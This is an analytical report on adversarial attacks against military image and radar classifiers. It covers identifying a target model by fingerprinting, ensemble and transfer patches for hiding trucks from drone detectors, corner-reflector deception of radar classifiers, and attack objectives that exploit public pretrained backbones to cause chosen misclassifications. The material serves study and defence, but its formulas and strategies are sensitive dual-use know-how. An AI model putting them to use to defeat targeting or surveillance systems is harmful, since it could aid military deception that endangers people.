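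In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model to 39 of 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model matched the base on ten. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The test by Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4 percent at the same error rate.

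The models in the Stemma experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, fewer than the gpt-oss-20b model that EdgeRunner adapted for soldiers. Neither team tested a case in which the developer was trying to hide the base model. *SetPrint* (2026), which proposes another method of this kind, describes identifying a model from its generated text alone as still challenging.

An intelligence service could easily ask a few thousand questions if it had access to the system, but a military assistant on a closed network doesn't take questions from outsiders. The service would need an insider, a captured device that still works, or a social media bot that the other side allows to talk to strangers.

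An adversary might be able to identify a model from intercepted traffic, without asking it questions. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) distinguished ten open models by features of their encrypted traffic, such as packet size and timing. Timing also depends on the server and on what people ask, so an eavesdropper would probably need to reproduce the target's set-up to learn what traffic each model produces on it. An assistant that runs entirely on a soldier's device produces no such traffic.

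### Preparing for several models at once

An adversary who cannot identify the model can still attack an ensemble, which is a group of surrogates that together cover the likely candidates. The attacker looks for one change d that raises the loss on all of them:

$$\max_d \sum_i p_i\,L\big(f_i(x+d),\,y\big),$$

where f_i is candidate i and p_i is the probability the attacker gives it. The gradient of this sum is the weighted sum of the candidates' separate gradients. Where these agree, the attack works as it would on a single model. Where they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, so the result is usually weaker on any one candidate than an attack made for that candidate alone.

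This works best with a short list of candidate models. Cheap onboard hardware, such as The Fourth Law's vision modules, which cost about $70 according to DroneXL, rules out the largest models. Developers in a hurry are also likely to choose a popular model with good documentation. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker's list can be short because developers tend to get pretrained models from a few well-known companies.

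Suppose an army wants to hide its trucks from enemy drones with a printed patch, and has narrowed the drones' detector down to five candidates. All the numbers in this table are invented. The last three columns give the attack success rates of three patches.

| Candidate | Share of enemy drones | Patch made for A | Patch made for A, B and C | Patch made for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
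| B | 25% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 12% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| E | 8% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 44% | 53% | 50% |

The patch for three models does best on average, although it is weaker against A than the patch made for A alone. An army that knew the five candidates but not their shares, and chose one at random, could expect to succeed 32 percent of the time. The ranking depends on how much weaker a patch becomes when it has to work on several models. If the three-model patch succeeded less than about 49 percent of the time against A, B and C, the army would do better to use the patch made for A alone.

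The same average can also carry different risks. If the enemy flies a mixture of models, the patch made for A protects a truck in 44 percent of encounters. But the shares might instead be the army's estimates of how likely each model is to be the one that every enemy drone uses. Then the same patch has a 40 percent chance of working very well everywhere and a 60 percent chance of failing almost everywhere. A cautious commander might prefer the patch for all five, which works half the time whichever model the enemy uses.

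### When the guess is wrong

Five candidates may be far too few. Besides YOLOv8, Ultralytics has maintained YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and newer versions have followed. Three versions in three sizes, each with two possible sets of starting weights, make 18 combinations, and three possible image resolutions raise that to 54. If all 54 were equally likely and the success rates for a single-model patch stayed the same, a patch for one of them would work 21 percent of the time, hardly more often than a patch made for the wrong model. The real figure would probably be higher, because neighbouring sizes of the same detector are similar. But private fine-tuning can weaken the attack even when the adversary guesses the right combination.

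The army may not notice that it has guessed wrong. Suppose an unpainted truck survives 70 percent of drone passes because of jamming, bad weather or pilots who miss. A patch that fools the detector 80 percent of the time raises this to 94 percent, and one that fools it 20 percent of the time raises it to 76 percent. A truck with the worse patch would survive five passes in a row about 25 percent of the time, and its crew would then think the patch worked. A truck with no patch would survive all five 17 percent of the time. The army would need to watch dozens of passes to tell a good patch from a bad one with any confidence, and the enemy might retrain its detector before then.

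## How much do a known architecture and known training data help an attacker?

The truck example used invented success rates for the patch, 80 percent against the detector its makers had guessed and 20 percent against any other. In several real experiments, a wrong guess lowered the success rate much less, although the models were simpler than any likely to be in a weapon.

### Five attackers and one small network

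Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker by giving five attackers different amounts of information. The researchers trained the target, a small convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the whole picture, on CIFAR-10. This public dataset has about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cars, trucks, ships and dogs. The network labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

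Each attacker then used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that were not in the network's training data. The attackers could change every pixel, but none knew the random seed used to train the network. An attacker who did not know the weights trained a surrogate network, and one who did not know the architecture guessed it wrong.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
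|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 points | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 points | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The attacker with full knowledge lowered the network's accuracy by only 10 percentage points more than the attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data. The latter still did 85 percent as much damage and left the network not much better than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time.

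The gradient explains why so little knowledge can go so far. Let g_S be the surrogate's gradient and g_T the target's. The attacker pushes every pixel value by ε in the direction of the surrogate's sign, so the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)\cdot g_T \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_1\,(2q-1),$$

where ‖g_T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g_T, and q is the share of that sum at pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. A perfect copy of the target has q = 1. A surrogate that agrees with the target only by chance has q = 0.5 and achieves nothing. At q = 0.6 the attacker gets a fifth of the full effect. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values to push, and the full effect may be several times what it takes to change the label. A fifth can then be enough, and better knowledge adds little.

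Knowing the architecture alone helped the attacker by 3 points, knowing the training data alone by 2, and knowing both by 8. These differences are weak evidence, however. With 10,000 pictures, chance in which pictures were chosen would change each figure by only about 0.4 of a point, but retraining the networks from other seeds might change it more, and the RAND team gives only one figure for each attacker.

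One reading of these results is that secrecy protected very little. Zhang and colleagues concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage, and that a military should weigh this against the burden of hiding them. Another is that public components reduce the attacker's effort. The RAND team rates the effort as high for an attacker who must collect and label a dataset, medium for one who has the data and must only train a model, and low for one who has the weights. If the defender used a public architecture and public data, the attacker can download both and train a model, which reduces the effort to medium. For this reason, and because results will vary from case to case, the team still advises the Pentagon to protect its weights and training data first.

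A difference of only ten points in accuracy can also matter to someone hiding from a network, because a network that is right 18 percent of the time recognises more than twice as many objects as one that is right 8 percent of the time.

The experiment has several limits, and most of them probably make the gap look smaller than it would be in practice:

- The attack was a weak one. An attacker with the weights could have used projected gradient descent and probably pushed the accuracy well below 8 percent.
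- The wrong guess about the architecture may have been nearly right. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, while a note describes the target as a simple three-layer network. The numbers may really be counts of filters, in which case the two networks differed only in width.
- The attacker's own data may have been nearly the same as the defender's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the surrogate came out very similar to the target. When they heavily blurred the training pictures of the attacker who knew neither fact, the network's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent. But a blurred picture of a truck is still a picture of the same truck.

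The attackers also delivered their changes digitally, which no army can count on doing. Each had either all of the weights or none, so the experiment did not directly test an attacker who has downloaded the target's backbone. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses.

### From one detector to another

Detectors are closer to what drones carry. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested patches on eight detectors in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Seven belong to the YOLO family. The eighth, Faster R-CNN, has a different design that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. The researchers made a patch for each detector, added it digitally to photographs of pedestrians, and tested every patch on every detector.

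Each detector's output on the clean photographs counts as the right answer, so every detector starts with a mean average precision of 100 percent. A more effective patch lowers that score further. The table gives scores for five of the detectors on INRIA, a public set of pedestrian photographs. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Target | Score left by the patch made for it | Average score left by patches made for the other seven |
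|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 7.4% | 16.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0% | 20.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4% | 35.5% |
| Average of all eight | 10.4% | 16.4% |

The paper's table and text differ on which axis shows the target. The rows above follow the text. If the text is right, the most effective patch against five of the eight detectors is the one made for that detector, but if the table is right, this is true of only one. The averages in the last row are the same either way. On photographs from COCO, a larger and more varied public set, the corresponding averages are 3.8 and 10.5 percent.

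As in RAND's work, a patch made for the right detector works better, but one made for the wrong detector still has most of the effect. The gap is wider for newer detectors. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 score two to three times as high with the wrong patch as with the right one, so an attacker has more reason to find out the exact version when the target is recent.

A neighbouring version isn't always a good substitute. When the researchers used the INRIA patches made for YOLOv8 against YOLOv9, and vice versa, the score was 12.4 percent in one direction and 25.7 percent in the other. Different sizes of one version may be closer substitutes. The same swap between YOLOv3 and its reduced version, YOLOv3-tiny, left scores of 5.7 and 9.4 percent, which is some support for the idea that an attacker who knows the version doesn't need to know the size.

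The choice of target made more difference than the choice of surrogate. YOLOv2 failed almost completely against every patch, while Faster R-CNN kept more than a quarter of its score even against the patch made for it. The attacker's method also mattered a lot. Yan and colleagues tested an older method, AdvPatch, which left YOLOv8 with 16.2 percent, apparently using a patch made for that detector. Their own method did about as well on average with patches made for a different detector. Another older method, UPC, left 58.9 percent, so covering part of a person with a printed square probably accounts for less than half of the effect.

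These results all concern people photographed from the ground, who fill much more of the picture than a truck does from the air. The closest test on vehicles seen from above covers only an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 detector whose architecture and training data are public. Its developers pretrained it on COCO and fine-tuned it on Cars Overhead With Context, a public set of cars seen from above. In digital tests, patterned strips around a car cut the detector's objectness score, its confidence that any object is there, by up to 85.5 percent. Woo and Lee gave the attacker full knowledge to find the upper limit of the attack's effect, so the figure can't show how much less a worse-informed attacker would achieve. However, anyone who learned the architecture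 and training data could train a very similar detector.

*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) reports how well attacks on overhead images transfer between models, though its models label a whole scene rather than find vehicles in it. The attack adds artificial cloud to the picture. Clouds designed on ResNet101, a large public network, fooled other networks 47.9 percent of the time on average, more than clouds designed on any other surrogate. Attacks transferred much better from complex networks to simple ones than from simple to complex, where two of the success rates were only 30 and 36 percent. If the same holds for detectors, it favours the attacker, because the network on a cheap drone has to be small while the attacker can design the attack on a network of any size.

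Some studies report how much a detector's confidence falls rather than whether it misses objects, which makes transfer harder to judge. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that patches designed for Faster R-CNN changed the confidence of other detectors by an average of 39.1 percent when made and applied digitally, and 52.4 percent when made and applied in the physical world. If a patch halves a detector's confidence in a truck from 90 to 45 percent, and the detection threshold is 25 percent, the detector still reports the truck.

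### Radar classifiers and shared data

An attacker needs little to start practising against radar classifiers trained on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) reports that AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, has about 300,000 weights and reaches 98.1 percent accuracy on MSTAR. AConvNet's creators have released their code.

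*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from the US Air Force's research office, simulated a way to fool such classifiers with corner reflectors. Each reflector is three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back where it came from, so it shows up as a bright spot. The attacker places four reflectors on or near a vehicle without knowing which direction the radar pulse will come from. A search program tries many arrangements on a classifier and keeps the ones that fool it most often.

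Arrangements optimised on AConvNet fooled that model 69.1 percent of the time and AlexNet, a standard network for ordinary photographs, 76.9 percent of the time. Arrangements optimised on other surrogate models, however, were less successful when the target was a different model. MobileNetV2 was the hardest target to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker used.

Lemeire and colleagues also ran a control, which many such studies lack. Four reflectors in random positions, still facing four different ways, fooled AConvNet only 7.4 percent of the time. Practising on an MSTAR classifier therefore raised the success rate by about 60 percentage points, and much of that gain could carry over to a different classifier. But an attacker can also do damage without a model. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues at RAND put a single reflector at the centre of each vehicle, and the mean average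 precision of their radar detector fell from 57 to 32 percent.

Knowing the radar's viewing angle helped more than knowing the model. With one reflector, Lemeire and colleagues achieved 47.3 percent when they knew the angle only to within 45 degrees either way, and up to 99.2 percent when they knew it exactly. The second figure is inflated because they tested the reflector on the same image they had used to place it. Still, it suggests that an army planning such a deception should focus on the aircraft's flight path before the network's architecture, and a public component doesn't reveal the flight path.

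*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of eight standard networks, each between 96 and 99.7 percent accurate on MSTAR. The fast gradient sign method fooled them 69.8 percent of the time on average. The paper's own attack, which bends the image slightly instead of adding noise, averaged 78.6 percent and ranged from 70.6 to 85.9. It bends the background more than the vehicle because the researchers argue that these classifiers rely too heavily on the ground around the vehicle. Models trained on the same few thousand images probably share this weakness. If so, a surrogate trained on MSTAR is a good guide to other MSTAR models but a worse one to a military classifier trained on different terrain.

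*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) shows most clearly how much it matters whether an attacker has the target's training data. It uses SAMPLE, a dataset of measured and synthetic (computer-generated) radar images. The researchers trained eleven target classifiers on the measured images. They then trained one surrogate on the same measured images and a second, with the same architecture as the first, on the synthetic images, and tried six attack methods with each.

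The best attack from the first surrogate succeeded 79.5 percent of the time, and the best from the second 42.5 percent. That 37-point drop is far larger than any in RAND's table, where blurring the attacker's data caused a drop of only 2. The two results are compatible because RAND's attacker practised on pictures much like the defender's, whereas a simulated radar image can differ from a measured one in unintended ways that affect a network. Attackers seem to need data from a source similar to the defender's, but not the defender's exact data.

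The paper treats the first surrogate as unrealistic because a real attacker would have neither the target model nor its training data. If a military trains on public radar images, however, the attacker can get the training data. Keeping the data private is only a partial defense, because an attacking army can take radar images of its own tanks. It would need a radar similar to the enemy's, at least in wavelength and resolution, and its access to one doesn't depend on what it can download.

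### Average success and single attempts

The results so far are averages over many images. Katzir and Elovici argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) that an attacker with only one chance needs to know whether a particular example will work, and can't find out.

In the first experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture, training method and training data, as RAND's second attacker did. The researchers trained one surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random numbers with which training began. The researchers then made 100,000 adversarial examples on the surrogate and tried each on all the targets. On average, an example fooled 8 percent of the targets and made only 2 percent give the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. With a larger network and CIFAR-10, the averages were 36 and 23 percent.

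RAND's attacker, with the same knowledge, cut accuracy from 73 to 10 percent. The difference is probably due to the size of the changes. Katzir and Elovici used a method that stops very close to the boundary between two labels, so their examples only just fooled the surrogate. By the formula above, a change just large enough to fool the surrogate must be about five times as large to fool a similar target if q is 0.6. RAND's attacker changed every pixel by the maximum allowed. The 8 percent is therefore a poor forecast for a painted patch, because its designer has good reason to make the change larger than the surrogate requires.

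Another experiment also supports their point about prediction. They trained two surrogates in the same way from different random starts and made matching sets of examples on each. The two surrogates gave the same result for 80 percent of the examples, but most of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Among the rest, agreement fell to 27 percent, and to 14 percent where the attacker wanted a particular label. The random start alone could therefore change an attacker's results.

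The researchers also tried the MNIST examples on random forests, which are large collections of simple decision trees and work quite differently from neural networks. The examples fooled 74 percent of the forests, against 8 percent of the networks that shared the surrogate's design. An example's success on the networks was only weakly correlated with its success on the forests (0.24). This is an extreme case of what happened with YOLOv2 and AlexNet, where the target's fragility mattered more than its similarity to the surrogate.

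Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers who are sensitive to failure will mostly leave transfer alone. They imagine a wanted traveller who could fool an airport's face recognition with 80 percent probability, and who stays at home because of the other 20. The conclusion depends on what failure costs. Let p be the probability that the attack works, G the gain if it does and C the loss if it doesn't. The attack is worth trying when

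$$pG>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{G+C}.$$

The traveller who refuses an 80 percent chance of getting through must think that capture is more than four times as bad as getting through is good. In some military cases, too, failure would do much more harm than success would do good. A commander who trusts a patch to protect a missile launcher, and leaves it in the open instead of in a barn, may lose the launcher. A spy service may lose a method that took years to develop, because a defender who discovers an attack can, according to Zhang and colleagues, easily retrain the model against it.

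If a patch fails on a supply truck that has to drive down the road anyway, the truck is roughly where it would have been without one, so C is little more than the cost of the paint and the risk that a strange pattern attracts a human observer. Even a patch that works one time in three could be worth having. An army with hundreds of trucks can also plan around an average success rate, which one traveller can't do. Decoys are a harder case because they depend on producing a particular wrong label, and that effect transferred worst in these experiments.

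Public components may help an attacker most by improving its odds of success. An attacker who knows the architecture and the data can train dozens of stand-ins, as Katzir and Elovici did, and discard every design that fools only a few of them. Their results suggest that this would help somewhat. On MNIST, success rates were similar for examples made from the same picture but varied a great deal between pictures, so some pictures were consistently better starting points than others. The attacker still couldn't be sure about any one target, but it would have a fair estimate of p, the chance of success, before risking a vehicle. Private training footage would make that estimate unreliable, because all the stand-ins would differ from the real detector in the same way, and a patch that beat every one of them could still fail.

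## How much do public pretrained weights give away?

An attacker's substitute model can share the target's architecture and training data and still have different weights. An attacker who knows which public backbone the target uses can get closer by downloading part of the target itself. If the developers froze the backbone, the attacker can compute its exact output for any image. The final layers, the labels and the private footage stay hidden, but in experiments on image classifiers, hiding them protected the models surprisingly little. It is much less certain that this holds for a detector in which an army has retrained every layer.

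### How a change in the features reaches the private layers

When developers add private layers h to a public backbone B, the model's answer to an image x is h(B(x)). The private layers receive only the features that B computes from the image. An attacker who can alter the image slightly so that B produces very different features can therefore change h's entire input without knowing anything about h.

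The chain rule splits the attacker's gradient in the same place:

$$g = J_B(x)^{\top}\,v ,$$

where the table J_B(x) gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value, and v gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. The public weights are enough to compute J_B. The private layers determine v, so the attacker needs a substitute for it.

The substitute that Arakelyan and colleagues chose is a loss that depends on the features alone. Their backbone attack solves

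$$\max_{x'}\; 1-\cos\big(B(x),\,B(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the attack turns the features as far from their original direction as the pixel limit allows. It uses projected gradient descent and starts with a small random change to the image, because the cosine is at its maximum when x′ equals x and the gradient there is zero. The attacker needs no labels, private data or queries.

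In an invented example, a model has two features and two labels. Its private layer scores "tank" with the weights (2, −1) and "truck" with the weights (−1, 3). An unaltered picture of a tank has the features (1.0, 0.2), so the "tank" score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the "truck" score is −1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = −0.4.

| Picture and backbone | Features | "Tank" | "Truck" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
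| Unaltered picture | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 | −0.4 | Tank |
| Altered picture, frozen backbone | (0.3, 0.8) | −0.2 | 2.1 | Truck |
| Same altered picture, fully fine-tuned backbone | (0.7, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Tank |
| Picture altered in another way, frozen backbone | (0.5, −0.6) | 1.6 | −2.3 | Tank |

In the second row, the attack works. In the third, the developers have fine-tuned the whole backbone, so the picture the attacker prepared on the public copy no longer produces the expected features. (For simplicity, the private layer is the same in every row.) The lead of "tank" over "truck" has shrunk from 2.2 to 0.5, but "tank" still has the higher score.

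The last row shows that the attack can fail even when the backbone is frozen. This alteration turns the features by about 61 degrees, slightly more than the 58 of the successful one, yet it makes the model more certain that the picture shows a tank. Subtracting the two sets of weights shows that the model answers "tank" whenever three times the first feature exceeds four times the second, so only movement in some directions helps the attacker, who doesn't know which. Real backbones produce hundreds of features, and most test models have at least ten labels, so a large move in almost any direction probably changes the label. A military model with only a few labels may leave more directions in which the features can move without changing it.

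### Attacks on public weights since 2020

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried a simpler attack. They trained a small network on 60,000 handwritten digits, then fine-tuned a copy of it on just 74 digits from another collection. They used the original network to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method and showed them to the fine-tuned copy, which got only 17.53 percent right. A network trained from scratch on the same 74 digits got more than 80 percent right when the digits were altered using the original network. In a third test, they altered digits using one fine-tuned network and showed them to another fine-tuned from the same ancestor, which got 70.59 percent right. The target's direct parent was therefore far more useful to the attacker than a sibling.

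That attack raised the loss for a known label, so the parent and its copy had to share labels. Most public backbones don't share labels with the military models built on them. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong avoided this requirement by attacking the features in the network's earliest layers. These layers mainly detect edges and textures, which are similar in all photographs, and Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changes these layers least.

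They made one noise pattern for each backbone, added it to every picture, and tested it on models fine-tuned for ten tasks, such as telling apart birds, cars and aircraft. On average, models built on one backbone mislabelled 72 percent of the pictures, compared with 78 percent for another and 95 percent for a third. But the rate for the first backbone was only 11 percent on house numbers and 15 percent on CIFAR-10. These rates include mistakes the models would have made without the noise, and the lowest rates may consist largely of such mistakes.

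An attacker who has the right backbone may still choose the wrong noise pattern by picking the one that does the most damage to the public copy. An older kind of universal noise fooled the pretrained model on 88 percent of ImageNet pictures, but fooled models fine-tuned from it on only 44 percent of their own pictures. The basic version of Ban and Dong's method fooled the pretrained model on 37 percent of pictures and the fine-tuned models on 67 percent.

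The next step was a patch, which is closer to something an army could paint on a vehicle. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), Zhou, Hu and colleagues attacked small backbones pretrained by 14 methods. They used unrelated pictures to design a noise pattern and a patch for each backbone, then tested both on models for four image collections, including one of traffic signs. The patch covered 3 percent of the picture, in the bottom right corner, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average. The noise succeeded less often, averaging between 61 and 88 percent depending on the backbone.

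A model that gives every picture the same label is wrong 90 percent of the time if there are ten equally common labels. Many of the patch results on ten-label collections are close to 90 percent, and Zhou and colleagues describe the altered pictures as bunching together in one part of the feature space, so the patch probably makes the model give nearly everything the same label. The attacker doesn't choose that label, so the patch won't hide a tank if the label happens to be "tank".

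Zhou and colleagues also tested Ban and Dong's method and found success rates of only 25 to 54 percent, compared with the original averages of 72 to 95 percent. They used smaller backbones, a tighter pixel limit and different pictures for designing the noise, and they had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Even so, the gap shows how much a success rate depends on the test conditions.

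In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) went back to preparing a separate alteration for each image. They studied vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into squares and compares them. Their attack starts with the first layer. If it can't change that layer's features enough, it finds the deeper layers whose features it can change most and attacks them together. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average across ten image datasets, three pretraining methods and three fine-tuning methods.

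They also found that the attacker can partly predict which alterations will succeed. The more an alteration changed the features in the public model, the more often it fooled the fine-tuned one. Katzir and Elovici had found such prediction nearly impossible, but their targets were trained from their own random starting weights. Having the target's pretrained weights seems to make an attack's success easier to predict, which may be as useful to an army as a higher average success rate.

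All the attacks on features up to this point caused some wrong answer. A decoy has to cause a particular one, and Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, published a method for this in May 2026. The attacker chooses a picture x_t of whatever the model should report, such as a tank, and looks for a small change d that minimises

$$\|B(x+d)-B(x_t)\|_2 .$$

If the backbone is frozen and produces identical features for two pictures, the private layers must give both the same label, as in Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting test. The attacker doesn't need the enemy's list of labels, because they can match the decoy's features to those of a picture of a tank. Making a decoy may therefore require much less knowledge of the private layers than one would expect from ordinary transfer attacks, where producing a chosen label is the hardest task.

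Lei and colleagues tested ten small backbones and three image datasets. The attack's average success rate was above 88 percent for eight of the nine pairings of attacker and target datasets. It fell to 61 percent in the ninth, where the attacker had only CIFAR-10 and the target classified a separate set of animal images. The attack also worked on CLIP, a widely used public backbone from OpenAI, with average success rates between 89 and 99.7 percent.

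These rates depend on a second network that designs new noise for every picture, but the paint on a vehicle can't change from one picture to the next. When Lei and colleagues used one fixed noise pattern, success fell from almost 100 percent to averages of 76, 35 and 9 percent on the three collections. The lower rates better indicate what paint could achieve, although the fixed noise still covered the whole picture, not just the vehicle.

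### Arakelyan's 352 models

Most of these studies were attempts to build a stronger attack, but in a study published in January 2025, Arakelyan and colleagues examined which facts about a model help an attacker most. They fine-tuned 352 models from 21 public backbones, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels), and separate sets of pet and flower photographs. They either froze the backbone or trained all of its weights, and added either one or three new layers. They then used each model in turn as the target and other models built on the same backbone as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

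The success of surrogate attacks depended most on whether the surrogate and the target had been fine-tuned in the same way, with the backbone either frozen or trained in both. Using the same training images was second most important, and the number of added layers hardly mattered. Targets with a frozen backbone were easy to fool, and surrogate attacks on them worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. Surrogate attacks were much weaker against fully fine-tuned targets, and knowing more about the fine-tuning made almost no difference.

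Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack, which uses no surrogate, did better than almost all the surrogate attacks and came close to the attack with full knowledge, whether or not the developers had frozen the backbone. They don't explain why full fine-tuning weakened it so much less than the surrogate attacks. One likely reason is that a surrogate attack is built to cross the boundaries set by the surrogate's final layers, which the target doesn't share, while the backbone attack pushes the features away from where they started.

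Their most striking result is that the backbone's weights alone helped an attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing every detail of how the developers had fine-tuned the target except its final weights. To simulate an attacker who knew those details, the researchers trained pairs of models with the same recipe but different batch sizes (the number of pictures the model processes between adjustments), then used one to attack the other.

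This supports the idea that the public part of a model is the part worth protecting, but less strongly than it seems to. All the models in the comparison started from the public weights of a single backbone, a network called ResNet-50 pretrained by a method called SwAV, so even the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights had the backbone. The experiment shows that the details of fine-tuning add little for an attacker who already has the backbone. It didn't test an attacker who had those details but the wrong backbone.

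The comparison also favors the backbone attack because the black-box attacker could query the target only ten times per picture, while such attackers usually get at least a thousand queries. Ten may be a reasonable limit in wartime, but the result can't show that knowing the backbone works better than a well-resourced black-box attack.

Success also varied widely with the task. The paper's figures for each backbone give these averages:

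| Pictures | Average transfer success |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 63% |
| Pets | 47% |
| Flowers | 29% |

As in Ban and Dong's study, these rates include pictures that the target would have mislabelled without any attack, which probably inflates the figure for CIFAR-100, where ordinary mistakes are common. The surrogate attacks were weaker on pets and flowers, where the model has to tell similar things apart. Distinguishing one armoured vehicle from another is more like these tasks. All the tests used digitally altered pictures, and every target was a classifier.

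### The advantage over a wrong guess

Arakelyan and colleagues didn't measure how much better an attacker does with the right backbone than with a wrong one, because their surrogates always shared the target's backbone. Two of the other studies published results that allow this comparison, and the table gives averages calculated from them. Within each study, the backbones had the same architecture and differed only in their pretraining.

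| The attacker practised on | Zhou and colleagues, any wrong label | Lei and colleagues, one chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own backbone | 70% | 100% |
| Another backbone pretrained on the same pictures | 64% | 73% |
| A backbone pretrained on different pictures | 52% | Not tested |

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of a noise pattern on traffic signs, using the right backbone gained the attacker only 6 percentage points over using another one pretrained on the same pictures. That is even less than the 10 points of accuracy that separated the best-informed and worst-informed attackers in RAND's experiment. An army that only wants to confuse a classifier may do nearly as well with any popular backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

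For attacks aimed at a chosen label, the average advantage was 27 points, but success across the 32 wrong guesses that Lei and colleagues tested ranged from 3.6 to 99.9 percent. An attacker practising on the wrong backbone might be lucky, but would have no way of knowing beforehand. These results are the clearest evidence that a public backbone helps an adversary, and they concern decoys more than camouflage.

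Both studies used closely related backbones. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) compares three that differ more, by attacking programs that use frozen backbones to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Alterations prepared on CLIP fooled programs built on Swin, and vice versa, about 56 percent of the time. Alterations prepared on either one fooled programs built on DINOv2, a backbone from Meta, only 8 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker facing DINOv2 therefore has a strong reason to find out which backbone the target uses. Transfer in the other direction worked better, with alterations prepared on DINOv2 fooling programs built on the other two about 30 percent of the time.

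Some of the benefit may come from shared pretraining rather than from the backbone's design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested two attack methods on programs that recognise faked images. The success of one method depended more on whether the surrogate and the target shared a backbone, while the success of the other depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. This fits the figures from Zhou and colleagues, where changing the pretraining pictures reduced the attacker's success more than changing the pretraining method did.

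### When the developers retrain everything

Full fine-tuning is the main reason to doubt that these results apply to military models, though the studies partly disagree about how much it protects. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it sharply weakened attacks through a surrogate but not attacks on the backbone itself. Zheng and colleagues found fully fine-tuned models harder to fool than models whose developers had frozen the pretrained weights and trained small additions, yet their attack's overall average success rate was still above 90 percent. Zhou and colleagues report that their noise and patch both still worked well.

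Lei and colleagues give the most detailed figures. After the developers' side had fine-tuned the whole backbone, the attack still produced the chosen label 84 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the backbone. The average over six backbones was 97 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for the same six when frozen, using the same collection of pictures. But the study had started with ten backbones, and the four missing from this test had resisted the attack best when frozen.

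Lei and colleagues say they got this result because the backbone's weights had settled during pretraining and hardly changed afterwards. That is plausible for their test. They pretrained the backbones on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on STL10, which has only 5,000 labelled training pictures. Nine of STL10's ten labels also occur in CIFAR-10, so the backbones had little new to learn. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned on a small amount of data.

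An army's detector has more to learn, because small, blurred vehicles seen from above or through a thermal camera look little like everyday photographs. Teams that retrain for each sector and type of drone may move the weights further. This matters because an attack built on the public copy works on the fine-tuned detector only if fine-tuning changes the result by less than the attack's margin. In the invented example, the public copy scored the altered picture 2.3 points higher for "truck" than for "tank", but fine-tuning moved the result 2.8 points back towards "tank", so the attack failed. An alteration with a margin of 3 points would still have worked.

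More training doesn't always help the defender, though. Ban and Dong tracked one model during fine-tuning on STL10. After five passes, it labelled 55 percent of the altered pictures correctly. After 19 passes, that figure had fallen to 29 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures had risen by less than two points. Training longer on the same pictures can apparently make a model more dependent on features that the attack disrupts. How much the fine-tuning pictures differ from the pretraining ones may matter more than how long fine-tuning lasts.

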